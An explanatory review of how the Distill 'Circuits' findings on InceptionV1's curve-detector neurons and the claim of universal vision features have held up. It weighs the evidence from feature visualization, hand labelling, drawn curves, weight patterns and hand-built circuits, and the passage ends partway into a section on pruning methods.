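# How the InceptionV1 curve detector findings and the claim of universal vision features have held up

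## What the Circuits researchers claimed about InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. A team mostly at Google built it in 2014 under the name GoogLeNet. Like other neural networks, it runs on internal numbers learned from examples, several million in this case, so its makers could say how well it classified pictures but not how it did so. In 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI tried to find out, neuron by neuron, and published the results in the online journal Distill as a series called "Circuits". They reported that some neurons detect curves and others detect a change from fine to coarse texture. They also claimed that a person can work out how the neurons detect these features by reading the network's internal numbers, and that other image networks end up with the same detectors. The series was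 an early project in what people now call mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network carries out.

### How the network works

InceptionV1 takes in an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The network turns this grid into new grids of numbers, layer by layer, and finally outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. It has 22 layers by the count in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014).

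Most of these are convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window across the previous layer's grids and does the same sum at every stop: it multiplies each number in the window by a fixed number, the weight for that place, and adds up the results. Where a weight is positive, activity at that place pushes the sum up; where it is negative, activity pushes the sum down. A final step, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces any negative result with zero. One such detector, with its own set of weights, is what the Circuits researchers mean by a neuron. Engineers would say "channel", because the detector runs at every position and so produces a whole grid of outputs. In symbols, the output of neuron $j$ at position $(x,y)$ is

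$$a_j(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_{u,v} w_{ij}(u,v)\, a_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ in the layer before, $(u,v)$ runs over the places in the window, $w_{ij}(u,v)$ is the weight for that place, and $b_j$ is a constant that raises or lowers the threshold for firing. With a window of 5 by 5, each pair of neurons has 25 weights between them, which one can print as a small picture. Much of the Circuits work consists of looking at such pictures.

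The two layers that matter most here are mixed3a and mixed3b (3a and 3b for short), early layers with 256 and 480 neurons. "3b:379" is neuron 379 of mixed3b. Each layer has four parallel branches. One uses windows of a single position, one uses 3-by-3 windows, one uses 5-by-5 windows, and one takes the maximum over a small area before computing its sum. To save computation, an extra step reduces the number of channels before the larger windows, from 256 to 32 in the 5-by-5 branch of mixed3b.

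A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the original image that can affect its output at one position. In the first layer, this is the window itself, 7 pixels on a side. The field grows with depth because each later window covers outputs that each depend on a patch of the image. The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list give a receptive field of at most 91 pixels on a side in mixed3b, which is large enough for a good stretch of an object's outline but seldom for a whole object such as a dog.

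Training sets the network's weights by adjusting them bit by bit to reduce the classification error, in this case on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. The labels name the object in each photograph and contain nothing about curves or textures, so any curve detector in mixed3b is a by-product of learning to name objects. Seven of these networks, with their predictions averaged, won the 2014 ImageNet challenge. The right label was missing from their top five guesses for 6.67% of the images, compared with 10.07% for a single network given a single crop of each image.

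By 2020 that result was old, and the Circuits researchers did not choose InceptionV1 for its accuracy. According to the contents page of the series on Distill, the network has around 10,000 neurons, which is a lot but few enough for a group to study one at a time. The first five layers, up to and including mixed3b, contain 1,056 of them.

### How to find out what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization produces a synthetic image that activates a neuron very strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier Distill article on the same network, describes a procedure that starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's output, changes the pixels to raise that output, and repeats the last two steps. Without further constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but looks like nothing recognizable. Practitioners therefore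 add constraints. For example, they penalize fine noise, or shift and rotate the image slightly at every step so that only robust patterns remain.

Dataset examples are real images, or crops of them, together with how strongly each one activates the neuron. Unlike a visualization, they cover weak responses as well as strong ones. Their weakness is that different features often appear together in photographs. If every strong example contains both a curve and a shiny rim, the examples alone cannot show which one the neuron responds to.

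The two methods can correct each other. For neuron 143 of mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, the plain visualization showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then made several visualizations at once, with a penalty for resembling one another, and some of these had no eyes. The dataset examples included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. So the neuron responds mostly to fur texture, and the first visualization showed one facet of that texture.

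Tuning curves come from the neuroscience of vision. The experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of a curve rotated through a full circle, and plots the neuron's response at each step. A detector for one orientation should respond most strongly at that orientation and less on either side. The plot is precise, but it covers only the property the experimenter thought to vary.

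### The three claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the series on 10 March 2020 with three claims about neural networks in general, and took their examples from InceptionV1:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these rigorously too.
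3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

In the first claim, a direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If $a$ lists the layer's outputs at some position and $v$ lists the weight on each, the strength of the feature is $v \cdot a$. The simplest direction is a single neuron, with a weight of one on that neuron and zero on the others. In practice, the researchers mostly worked with single neurons. Related neurons often come in families, such as curve detectors that differ only in orientation.

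Part of this claim is nearly true by definition, since any pattern of activity in a layer is a sum of directions. A test could refute only the other part, that each direction a network uses tracks something a person can put into words. Many researchers doubted this at the time. Some held that image networks pick up little beyond texture, and others that people had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Olah and colleagues replied that thousands of hours studying individual neurons had persuaded them that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable, but they gave no count to support "typical".

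The Circuits researchers acknowledged that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and called these neurons polysemantic. For example, neuron 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible feature in common. *Feature Visualization* had already shown this neuron in 2017 and remarked that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting weights, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be considered individually.

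Their explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This can work because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can separate the two signals, and the network needs one fewer neuron. Superposition is consistent with the first claim, since a feature may be any direction, but it makes looking at single neurons a less reliable way to find features.

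The second claim is about circuits, which are sets of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights that connect them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from the same year, Olah compares understanding a circuit to reading a program that names its variables, such as "is_line" and "is_curve", but has question marks in place of their definitions. The weights hold the missing definitions, but they can be interpreted only after one has worked out what each neuron stands for. A mistake about the neurons therefore carries over into the account of the weights, which affects how much trust a circuit deserves. The claim can still be tested fairly rigorously, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

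The third claim, universality, determines how useful the other two are beyond InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues wrote that if it holds in a strong form, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it on one network after another. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important networks and study each from scratch. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive this outcome, but not the failure of either of the first two claims. To support universality well, they wrote, researchers would need to characterize several features, show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Their own evidence fell well short of this, and they called it anecdotal.

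Olah and colleagues described all three claims as "deliberately speculative", following the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even at that risk. They also meant the claims partly as advice on how it is useful to think about networks. This makes the claims hard to judge, because the advice can stay useful even if the claims are false as statements of fact, and disproving a claim that was presented as speculative counts little against the researchers. The detailed reports on curves and textures are easier to test because they make definite statements about particular neurons and weights.

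### What Distill published and what is missing

The series was what Distill called a thread, a collection of short invited articles with room for commentary from experts in neighbouring fields and an open discussion channel. Distill asked readers to treat the content as early exploratory research, and articles had to meet a lower standard than full Distill papers. Earlier authors in the thread decided which suggested articles to include, and an editor with no stake in the decision stepped in only if they disagreed.

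The work on curves began as a single paper, which the researchers later split into three: one on how the curve neurons behave, one on the circuits that build them, and one comparing them across models. The article on behaviour came out in 2020, and Distill's contents page lists it as the first of three. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which covers the weights, followed on 30 January 2021.

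The series never included the planned article comparing curve detectors across models. Distill's contents page lists nine articles, and none is devoted to that comparison. The closest thing is a display in *Zoom In* that sets curve detectors from four networks side by side, part of the evidence that *Zoom In* calls anecdotal. The missing article would have tested universality, the claim with the thinnest support, on the best-studied family of neurons in the series.

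On 2 July 2021, five months after *Curve Circuits* appeared, the journal's editors announced a one-year hiatus that could be extended indefinitely (Distill, 2021). The editors were volunteers, several had burned out, and they no longer believed that running a journal was the best way to support this kind of article. Olah and Cammarata were two of the four people who drafted the notice. The thread remained formally open because published threads could still add material, and the editors did not explain the missing comparison in the notice. On the journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, they now list its years of operation as 2016 to 2021 and call the hiatus indefinite.

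Other researchers have since taken up the neurons, the methods and the claims. They part ways on four questions:

- Can one trust feature visualizations? Olah and colleagues treat them as evidence of cause, on the ground that the optimization put everything in the picture there to make the neuron fire more.
- Is the neuron the right unit? The first claim speaks of directions, but the work on curves and textures rests mainly on single neurons.
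- Are the circuit accounts complete? Olah and colleagues acknowledge many small weights whose role they do not understand. The weights they print also merge the squeezing step with the larger window after it, and so ignore the ReLU between the two.
- How far do the features recur, across networks with other designs and other training data, in deeper layers, and in the brains of animals?

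## The case that ten neurons detect curves

The Circuits researchers' 2020 article on behaviour deals mainly with ten neurons in mixed3b, which they studied more closely than any others. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries around its own orientation. Olah and colleagues put the radius of these curves at around 60 pixels. A full circle with that radius would be about 120 pixels across, too wide for a receptive field of at most 91 pixels, so the neurons respond to arcs. The researchers did not count neurons as curve detectors if they combine curves into shapes such as circles or spirals, or if they respond to straight lines or sharp corners.

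"Curve Detectors" uses curves as a test case in the dispute over whether neurons in image networks have meanings that people can describe. Most researchers accept that the first layer detects edges, and many doubted the reports of neurons for ears or faces. Curves lie between the two. They are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can make as many test images as needed. The neurons' layer, mixed3b, is close enough to the input that researchers can trace every chain of neurons back to the pixels.

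Two people can agree that a neuron often fires at curves and still disagree about whether it detects them. The researchers therefore split their position into four claims:

- *Causality:* the curve makes the neuron fire, and not something that tends to appear together with curves. For this they relied on feature visualization, and on a related way of picturing why a particular photograph excites the neuron.
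- *Generality:* the neuron responds to a wide variety of curves, with different radii, colours, brightness and texture. Their main evidence is a set of tests with drawn curves.
- *Purity:* the neuron has no meaningful second function, and its weak responses to edges and angles are a natural result of how it detects curves. Here they relied on photographs that one of them labelled by hand.
- *Family:* the neurons together cover all orientations. The evidence is what happens to their responses when a photograph or a drawn curve rotates.

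Some experiments took a lot of manual work, so the researchers ran them on a single neuron, 3b:379. They expected the main ideas to apply to the other nine.

### What makes 3b:379 fire

Every feature visualization of the curve neurons showed a curve, even when the researchers penalized the visualizations for resembling one another. If a curve neuron responded about equally strongly to something unrelated, these runs would have had a good chance of finding it. They could not find anything that excites the neuron only weakly, because the procedure searches for the strongest response. The researchers raised this problem themselves, and others have since questioned how much visualizations reveal even about strong responses.

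They therefore looked at how the neuron responds to ImageNet photographs. Before the ReLU, the weighted sum for 3b:379 averages about −200. The neuron fires when this sum is above zero, which happens in about 11% of cases. Among positive values, frequency falls exponentially as the value increases, so strong firing is very rare.

The researchers then drew random images from each level of activation. The strongest responses came from curves that resemble the feature visualization. Weak responses came from flawed curves, such as ones that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Most images near zero contained straight lines or no arc, though some contained curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's best orientation, so a curve that faces the wrong way suppresses the neuron more than the absence of a curve does.

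Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most show clocks, and from the photographs alone one might conclude that it is a clock detector. To find out what in an image was responsible, the researchers used attribution, which divides a neuron's response among its inputs. Since the sum before the ReLU has a separate term for each input, the contribution of neuron $i$ in mixed3a at one place in the window is simply

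$$c_i(u,v) = w_i(u,v)\, a_i(u,v)$$

The researchers took the absolute value of each input's contribution, to include inputs that inhibited the neuron, and ran feature visualization on the whole set at once. The resulting pictures show which properties of a photograph affected the neuron's activation. These pictures contained curves, and the researchers concluded that the curves in the photographs, not some accompanying object, made the neuron fire.

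### One researcher labels 800 images

Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated 3b:379. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, with bands 100 units wide. He sorted them into four groups:

- curves, where an arc at roughly the right orientation crosses most of the image;
- imperfect curves, which have at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc;
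- opposing curves, more than 45 degrees off;
- unrelated images, with no curve.

When the researchers compared the labels with the activations, the groups separated well. Strong activations went with curves.

Many images that activated the neuron were in neither of Cammarata's first two groups. Attribution pictures showed subtle curves in many of them. He had found such cases hard to judge because, after looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could not tell a faint curve from an illusion. The researchers suggested that 3b:379 is better than a human at spotting such curves.

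That may be right, but attribution is not an independent check. The pictures show what excites the mixed3a neurons that contribute most, and the neurons that feed a curve detector are mostly line detectors and simpler curve detectors, so the pictures are likely to contain lines and curves whatever is in the photograph. Cammarata also knew what the neuron was supposed to detect. Having a second labeller who did not know label the disputed images would have been a better test.

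The sampling also makes strong activations look far more common than they are, because it takes equal numbers from each band. When the researchers weighted each band by how often it occurs in ImageNet, the strong activations became too rare to see on the plot. Most of the time 3b:379 does not fire. When it does, it usually fires weakly, and most of these weak firings come from images that Cammarata did not label as curves.

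By a plain count, then, 3b:379 does not look much like a curve detector. The researchers proposed to weigh each firing by its strength instead, and called the result the contribution to expected value, meaning the neuron's average activation. Take an invented neuron that is silent in 90% of cases, fires at 10 in 9% of cases and fires at 100 in the remaining 1%. Its average activation is

$$0.09 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 100 = 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9$$

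Only one firing in ten is strong, but the strong ones supply 1.0 of the 1.9, or about 53%. With labels, the same calculation gives the share of the average that comes from a group of images $g$:

$$\text{share}_g = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, m_k\, s_{gk}}{\sum_k p_k\, m_k}$$

where $p_k$ is how often activations fall in band $k$, $m_k$ is the typical activation in that band, and $s_{gk}$ is the fraction of its images with label $g$. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55%.

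There is a good reason to use this measure regardless of the result it gives, although it is reasonable to be suspicious because it was introduced just after the simpler one gave an unwelcome answer. The next layer multiplies a neuron's activation by a weight, so an activation of 100 affects that layer ten times as much as an activation of 10. The researchers also considered the measure conservative, because some later steps take the maximum over an area and pass on only the highest activation.

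The researchers attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Both surely happen, but the labelling study can't distinguish them from a real second function, or from several small ones. The 55% figure is consistent with a noisy curve detector, but also with a neuron that owes a good part of its output to something other than curves, provided that this other input mostly causes weak firing.

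The study also could not measure recall, the share of all suitable curves to which the neuron responds. Clear curves are so rare in the dataset that even a low rate of labelling error can produce more false curves than real ones. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 images contain a clear curve and the neuron fires strongly for all 10. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the other images as curves, that adds about 100 false ones, and the neuron appears to respond to only 10 curves out of 110. In the actual data, 3b:379 fired weakly or not at all for most of the images labelled as curves. The researchers thought that labelling error and the rarity of curves explained at least part of this, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of how well a detector works.

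### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

The researchers took photographs that make a curve neuron fire, rotated them, and recorded the responses of all the curve neurons at each step. Each neuron's tuning curve has a roughly bell-shaped bump around one orientation, and as one neuron stops firing, the next one starts. Rotating a photograph doesn't change its content, so a difference in colour or subject cannot explain why the response passes from one neuron to the next. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, but it doesn't show what that thing is.

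To test whether the neurons detect curves, the researchers drew their own images, because they could set the radius and angle of each arc exactly instead of having to estimate them from photographs. Neuroscientists have long used this method. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), for example, tested cells in V4, an area of the visual cortex, with 366 shapes made by systematically combining convex and concave pieces of outline. Most of the cells responded best to shapes with a particular kind of boundary at a particular position.

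The Circuits researchers varied the orientation and curvature of a drawn curve and plotted each neuron's response as a heat map. The most effective drawings resembled the feature visualizations in orientation and curvature, and excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. This is less surprising than it would be with a bell-shaped distribution, where such a value would practically never occur, because activations that fall off exponentially reach extreme values more often. It is still remarkable that a simple drawing with no object in it can excite a neuron so strongly.

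On the heat map, the responses form a triangle because tightly bent curves excite a neuron over a wide range of orientations and flatter ones over a narrow range. The researchers attribute this to tighter curves containing more orientations, from a straight line, which contains no curve orientation, to a circle, which contains all of them. At the flat end, the neurons respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of angles. One can regard a straight edge as a curve of infinite radius, but the response to straight edges also raises the possibility that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation.

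Angles are a good test of that because they bend like curves, but at a single point. When the researchers varied the orientation of drawn angles, the responses formed two lines on the heat map, one for each side of the angle. Each line marked the orientations where that side was tangent to the curve that activates the neuron most. The response was strongest where the lines met, because there the angle came closest to that curve. As the researchers rounded the angle off in steps, the peak response rose and the space between the lines filled in, until the pattern became the triangle that curves produce. So the neurons respond to parts of a curve, but they respond more the closer the whole shape is to a smooth arc.

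Further drawings varied the shape's colour and whether it was an outline or filled in. As in the photographs, neither affected the response much. The neurons respond somewhat more when the two sides of a boundary have different colours, but it doesn't much matter which colours.

### Where the neurons behave oddly

The heat maps also show thin wisps where one would expect smooth shading. A barely noticeable change in orientation or curvature may shift the response by several standard deviations. The researchers called the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust", and found the same problem in edge detectors as early as the second layer. They had varied only two properties of the drawing. Since an image has thousands of pixels that could be changed, they suspected that a deliberate search would find more damaging changes.

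The neurons also respond a little more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers named this combing. When they used the neurons in a prototype that traces curves in photographs, the same unwanted lines appeared in the tracings. They offered several explanations, none clearly stronger than the others. Curves in the modern world often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Responding to the lines might help the neurons detect fur, or increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings. It might also be a side effect of a shortcut in the circuit, with no use of its own.

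The layers on either side of mixed3b also have curve neurons, but their responses are less clean. In the two layers before it, the neurons respond to curves of one orientation and, more weakly, to curves facing the opposite way. The ten neurons in mixed3b don't have these extra responses, which the researchers called echoes.

In mixed4a, the next layer, neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward curves that also responds at two other angles. Dataset examples explain the extra responses by showing that the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers decided that "tilted 3D circle" describes it better than "curve". They presented the case as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, because abstract shapes give way to objects in mixed4a and researchers have to choose which word fits.

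The case of 4a:406 also has some bearing on the neurons in mixed3b. If researchers had tested 4a:406 only with drawn curves, they would have classified it as a slightly messy curve detector. They needed photographs to find out that it responds even more strongly to a saucepan. The researchers studied responses to photographs very carefully for 3b:379, but they did not do the same labelling study for the other nine neurons.

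### How well the data support each claim

The claim that curves cause these neurons to fire has the best support, though more from the drawn curves than from the feature visualizations the researchers cited for it. A feature visualization contains comb-like lines and contrasting colours as well as the curve, so it doesn't isolate the cause. A drawing contains only what the experimenter puts in it, so if the response rises as an angle becomes rounder, the change in shape must be the cause. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) corrected small errors in a copy of the network made for newer software, repeated the drawn-curve test on the same neurons, and again found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations.

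The broad pattern of the neurons' responses holds across the properties that the researchers varied. The neurons tolerate large differences in radius and colour, but can still react sharply to a minute change in angle. Anyone using one to measure curves would therefore have to average its responses over many similar curves.

The rotation test strongly supports one part of the family claim, that the neurons are versions of one detector. The other part, that they cover every orientation, is more doubtful. Gorton found gaps between them, and *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes them as coarse readings of a single continuous structure.

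Purity has the weakest support. It is a claim that something is absent, which is hard to establish, and the detailed evidence comes from one neuron and one labeller. In that evidence, nearly half of the average activation comes from images outside the two curve groups. Olah and colleagues wrote that their arguments do not fully exclude a rare secondary case, and claimed only that any other stimuli must be rare or cause weaker activations. Most of 3b:379's firings are weak, so other stimuli could account for more of them than it might seem.

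It is unclear how far any of this extends to other neurons. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. They argued that such effort is not usually necessary, because a feature visualization and some dataset examples are enough to grasp a family's main function, and their first impression of the curve family had been correct. But one case is too few to establish how often first impressions are correct, and many of the other neurons in the early layers got only a few minutes of attention.

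The researchers expected the weights to provide further evidence for purity. If a neuron had a second function, some of its connections should serve that function, and tracing them all might reveal it. Another check is to build copies of the neurons with weights set by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, these hand-built neurons respond to drawn curves approximately as the originals do across a range of radii and orientations.

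## The case that the curve circuit can be read from the weights

To build a curve detector by hand, one has to know what inputs the real ones take. According to Olah and colleagues, the ten curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler "early curve detectors" in mixed3a. The weights on these inputs form patterns that people can understand. The Circuits researchers took this as evidence that they had understood the ten neurons correctly, and as support for their second general claim, which is about circuits.

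### From edges to curves

*Curve Circuits* traces the construction from the pixels upwards. The first layer contains Gabor filters, neurons that respond to an edge or a stripe at one angle within a few pixels. The next layers combine these into rough line detectors, and then into cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors. In mixed3b, the network combines lines and early curves into the full curve detectors. Each step works in much the same way. A neuron detects a long shape by adding up the evidence for the right short piece at each point along it.

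The last step, from early curve detectors to full curve detectors, is the easiest to see in the weights. The weights between one early detector and one full detector form a 5 by 5 grid. When both neurons prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights form an arc of that orientation, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. So at each place along the arc, the full detector fires more if the early detector responds to a short stretch of curve that runs in the arc's direction. Olah and colleagues call these stretches tangent curves.

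If the early detector is tuned to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If its orientation is close to the later detector's but not the same, the positive weights are often larger on one side of the arc. An arc changes direction along its length, so a slightly misaligned early detector matches one end better than the other. The account predicts this asymmetry, which would be unlikely to arise by chance.

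### A worked example

Here is an invented detector with the same structure, reduced to three positions along an arc. At each position $p$, it has an input $m_p$ from an early detector that matches the arc there, with a weight of 1, and an input $o_p$ from the early detector for the opposite orientation, with a weight of −1. The bias is −1.5. Its output is

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{p=1}^{3} (m_p - o_p) - 1.5\Big)$$

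Each input is 1 if the early detector finds its piece of curve and 0 if it doesn't.

| Image | Matching inputs | Opposing inputs | Sum including bias | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Matching curve with one bad stretch | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight line that matches only in the middle | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Opposing curve | 0 | 3 | −4.5 | 0 |

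This is roughly how 3b:379 behaves with photographs, though the real neurons are less strict about straight edges.

The negative weights may look unnecessary, because the bias alone would have silenced the detector for an opposing curve. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this puzzle for image networks in general. It points out that the ReLU discards the size of a negative sum, so there is no reason for a network to learn negative weights merely to make that sum more negative.

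The negative weights in the curve circuit are probably useful because the inputs contain echoes, which are weak responses to curves facing the opposite way. If an echo is 40% as strong as the proper response, and an opposing curve with high contrast makes every early detector fire at twice its usual strength, then the three opposing inputs are 2 each and the three matching inputs are 0.8 each. Without the negative weights, the sum would be $3 \times 0.8 - 1.5 = 0.9$, and the detector would fire at a curve facing the wrong way. With them, the sum is $0.9 - 3 \times 2 = -5.1$, and the detector does not fire. For a matching curve with the same contrast, the sum is $3 \times 2 - 3 \times 0.8 - 1.5 = 2.1$, so it still fires. This would explain why the ten neurons in mixed3b have no echoes of their own.

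### The same circuit, rotated

Nobody has to work out the circuit separately for each of the ten neurons, because the weights rotate with the preferred orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe many families with this kind of symmetry, which they call equivariance. For the curve family, it means that rotating the image has the same effect as reshuffling the neurons:

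$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, and $f(x)$ lists how strongly each of the ten detectors fires at some position. On the left, $g$ rotates the image by a tenth of a circle around that position, and on the right it shifts every entry in the list by one place.

The article shows the corresponding symmetry in the weights for four orientations, 90 degrees apart. Four early detectors and four full detectors have 16 grids of weights between them. If one numbers the orientations from 0 to 3 and starts again at 0 after 3, the symmetry is

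$$w_{i+1,\,j+1}(Ru) = w_{ij}(u)$$

where $w_{ij}(u)$ is the weight from early detector $i$ to full detector $j$ at place $u$ in the window, and $R$ is a quarter-turn around the centre. Only four of the 16 grids are then really different, one for each angle between the two detectors. The whole circuit, starting from the pixels, has about 50,000 weights, and by the researchers' estimate such symmetries reduce what one has to understand by a factor of about 50.

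The researchers say they picked these four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, which makes the symmetry look neater than it can be for the whole family. A quarter-turn moves each position in a 5-by-5 grid exactly onto a grid position, but a 36-degree turn, the average step between ten detectors, puts most positions between grid points. The weights of all ten are therefore at best approximate rotated copies of each other.

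The same article shows that some neurons detect colour contrast. They excite a line detector when the colour changes across its line and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line, regardless of the hues. Since line detectors feed the curve detectors, this may be why the curve neurons respond somewhat more to a boundary between any two colours.

### Which later features use the curves

In mixed4a, the next layer, curve detectors feed neurons that detect circles, spirals and the curvature of three-dimensional objects. A circle looks the same at every rotation, so a circle detector combines curves of all orientations, each at its own place around the centre. Other neurons detect evolutes, star-like shapes whose sides bow inwards. These arrangements recur at several sizes. Small curve detectors combine into a small circle detector in mixed3a, medium ones into a medium evolute detector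 in mixed3b, and the large ones in mixed3b into large circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a.

Olah and colleagues count this as evidence that the ten neurons detect curves, because the features that use them naturally involve curves and use them in the expected way. If the neurons also had a quite different second function, it should show up in some later neuron's weights, but a second function that is useful to the same later neurons might not. For example, if 3b:379 also fired weakly at some texture that often marks the edge of a round object, a neuron that detects round objects could use both signals through the same weight, and the weight would not look unusual.

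### The network with weights set by hand

In his 2020 slides, Olah asked how the team could know that it wasn't fooling itself, and gave two answers. The first was that editing a circuit has the expected effect. When the researchers removed a neuron that detects heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. The second was a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for rewriting a program from an understanding of what it does. The researchers wrote a small Python program that set the weights of a new network according to their account of the circuit, without copying any from InceptionV1. The new network had hundreds of neurons over five layers and ended in curve detectors.

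The hand-built copies respond to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the originals do. The main difference is that the copies are not robust to variations in colour and texture, which the originals mostly tolerate. In InceptionV1, shape-detecting neurons also take in increasingly sophisticated information about texture and surface appearance from layer to layer, while the hand-built network has only the basic geometry.

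The result is impressive because very few people have written a working part of an image network by hand after studying a trained one. It shows that the circuit as the researchers describe it is enough to detect drawn curves. It doesn't show that InceptionV1 does nothing else, since two programs can agree on simple inputs and differ on complicated ones. It also can't show that 3b:379 has no second function, because the researchers would not have built one into the copy. Testing on photographs would be more informative, because the difference between the real neuron's response and the copy's would measure what the account leaves out.

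The comparison that opens *Curve Circuits* uses only drawn curves. A stricter test would replace the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-built ones, then measure how much accuracy the network loses and whether its circle detectors still work. Two later studies, by Hamblin and colleagues and by Rajaram and colleagues, test circuits in image networks by removing parts of them, but neither substitutes hand-built neurons.

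### What the printed weights leave out

The grids that the researchers print are not quite the weights that InceptionV1 uses, because the curve detectors' branch has a ReLU between the reduction to 32 channels and the 5-by-5 window. The sum for curve neuron $j$ is really

$$z_j = b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{32} \sum_u r_{kj}(u)\, \max\Big(0,\; c_k + \sum_{i=1}^{256} s_{ik}\, a_i(u)\Big)$$

where $a_i(u)$ is the output of mixed3a neuron $i$ at place $u$, $s_{ik}$ is its weight in intermediate channel $k$, $r_{kj}(u)$ is the weight of that channel in the curve neuron, and $b_j$ and $c_k$ are biases. The printed weight leaves out the inner maximum and multiplies the two steps together:

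$$w_{ij}(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{32} s_{ik}\, r_{kj}(u)$$

This is exact as long as every intermediate channel is above zero. When a channel is below zero, the printed weights can be misleading. For example, suppose a channel computes $\max(0,\, p - q)$ from two neurons $p$ and $q$, and a curve neuron has a weight of −1 on that channel. The printed weights are −1 for $p$ and +1 for $q$, so $q$ appears to excite the curve neuron. But if only $q$ fires, the channel stays at zero and the curve neuron is unaffected, so $q$ can only cancel the inhibition from $p$.

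The Circuits researchers knew that the combined weights leave out the ReLU, but considered them a useful way to look at the circuit. More generally, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues observe in a 2025 conference paper that steps like the ReLU make it difficult to trace a computation through a layer. They therefore study networks whose layers have no such steps, and report that these networks perform competitively.

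The other omission is the long tail of small weights that the researchers could not explain. Each curve neuron has 256 × 25 = 6,400 printed weights. The diagrams in *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* show each neuron with only its most strongly weighted inputs. Some of the remaining weights come from neurons that nobody can name. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 out of 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers.

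Many small weights can together outweigh a few large ones, or they can mostly cancel out. Suppose that 100 of the 6,400 weights are 1, the other 6,300 are 0.02 in size, and all inputs are equally active. The large weights contribute 100. If the small weights all have the same sign, they contribute 126, but if their signs are random, they typically contribute only about 1.6 in either direction. Looking at the weights one by one doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

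Some of the small weights can also be explained as a by-product of the architecture. All 6,400 numbers come from the neuron's own 32 × 25 = 800 weights and the weights of the reducing step, which it shares with the other neurons in its branch. A curve neuron's weights on the mixed3a neurons therefore cannot vary independently. If it uses an intermediate channel because that channel carries early curves, it also gets small weights on whatever else the channel carries. Someone would have to measure how much of the tail this explains.

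### How much of a response a small circuit preserves

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) tried to measure how complete a small circuit is. Their example is the Circuits researchers' car neuron. A diagram that shows only its inputs from the wheel, window and car-body detectors omits all its other connections. They ask what justifies omitting those connections and how much of the neuron's original response would remain without them.

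Their method removes connections and then checks the response. The unit of removal is the kernel, the small grid of weights between one pair of neurons. The best of their methods gives each kernel a score, based on how much the target neuron's output $f$ should change if the kernel were gone:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,y} \left| a(x,y)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a(x,y)} \right|$$

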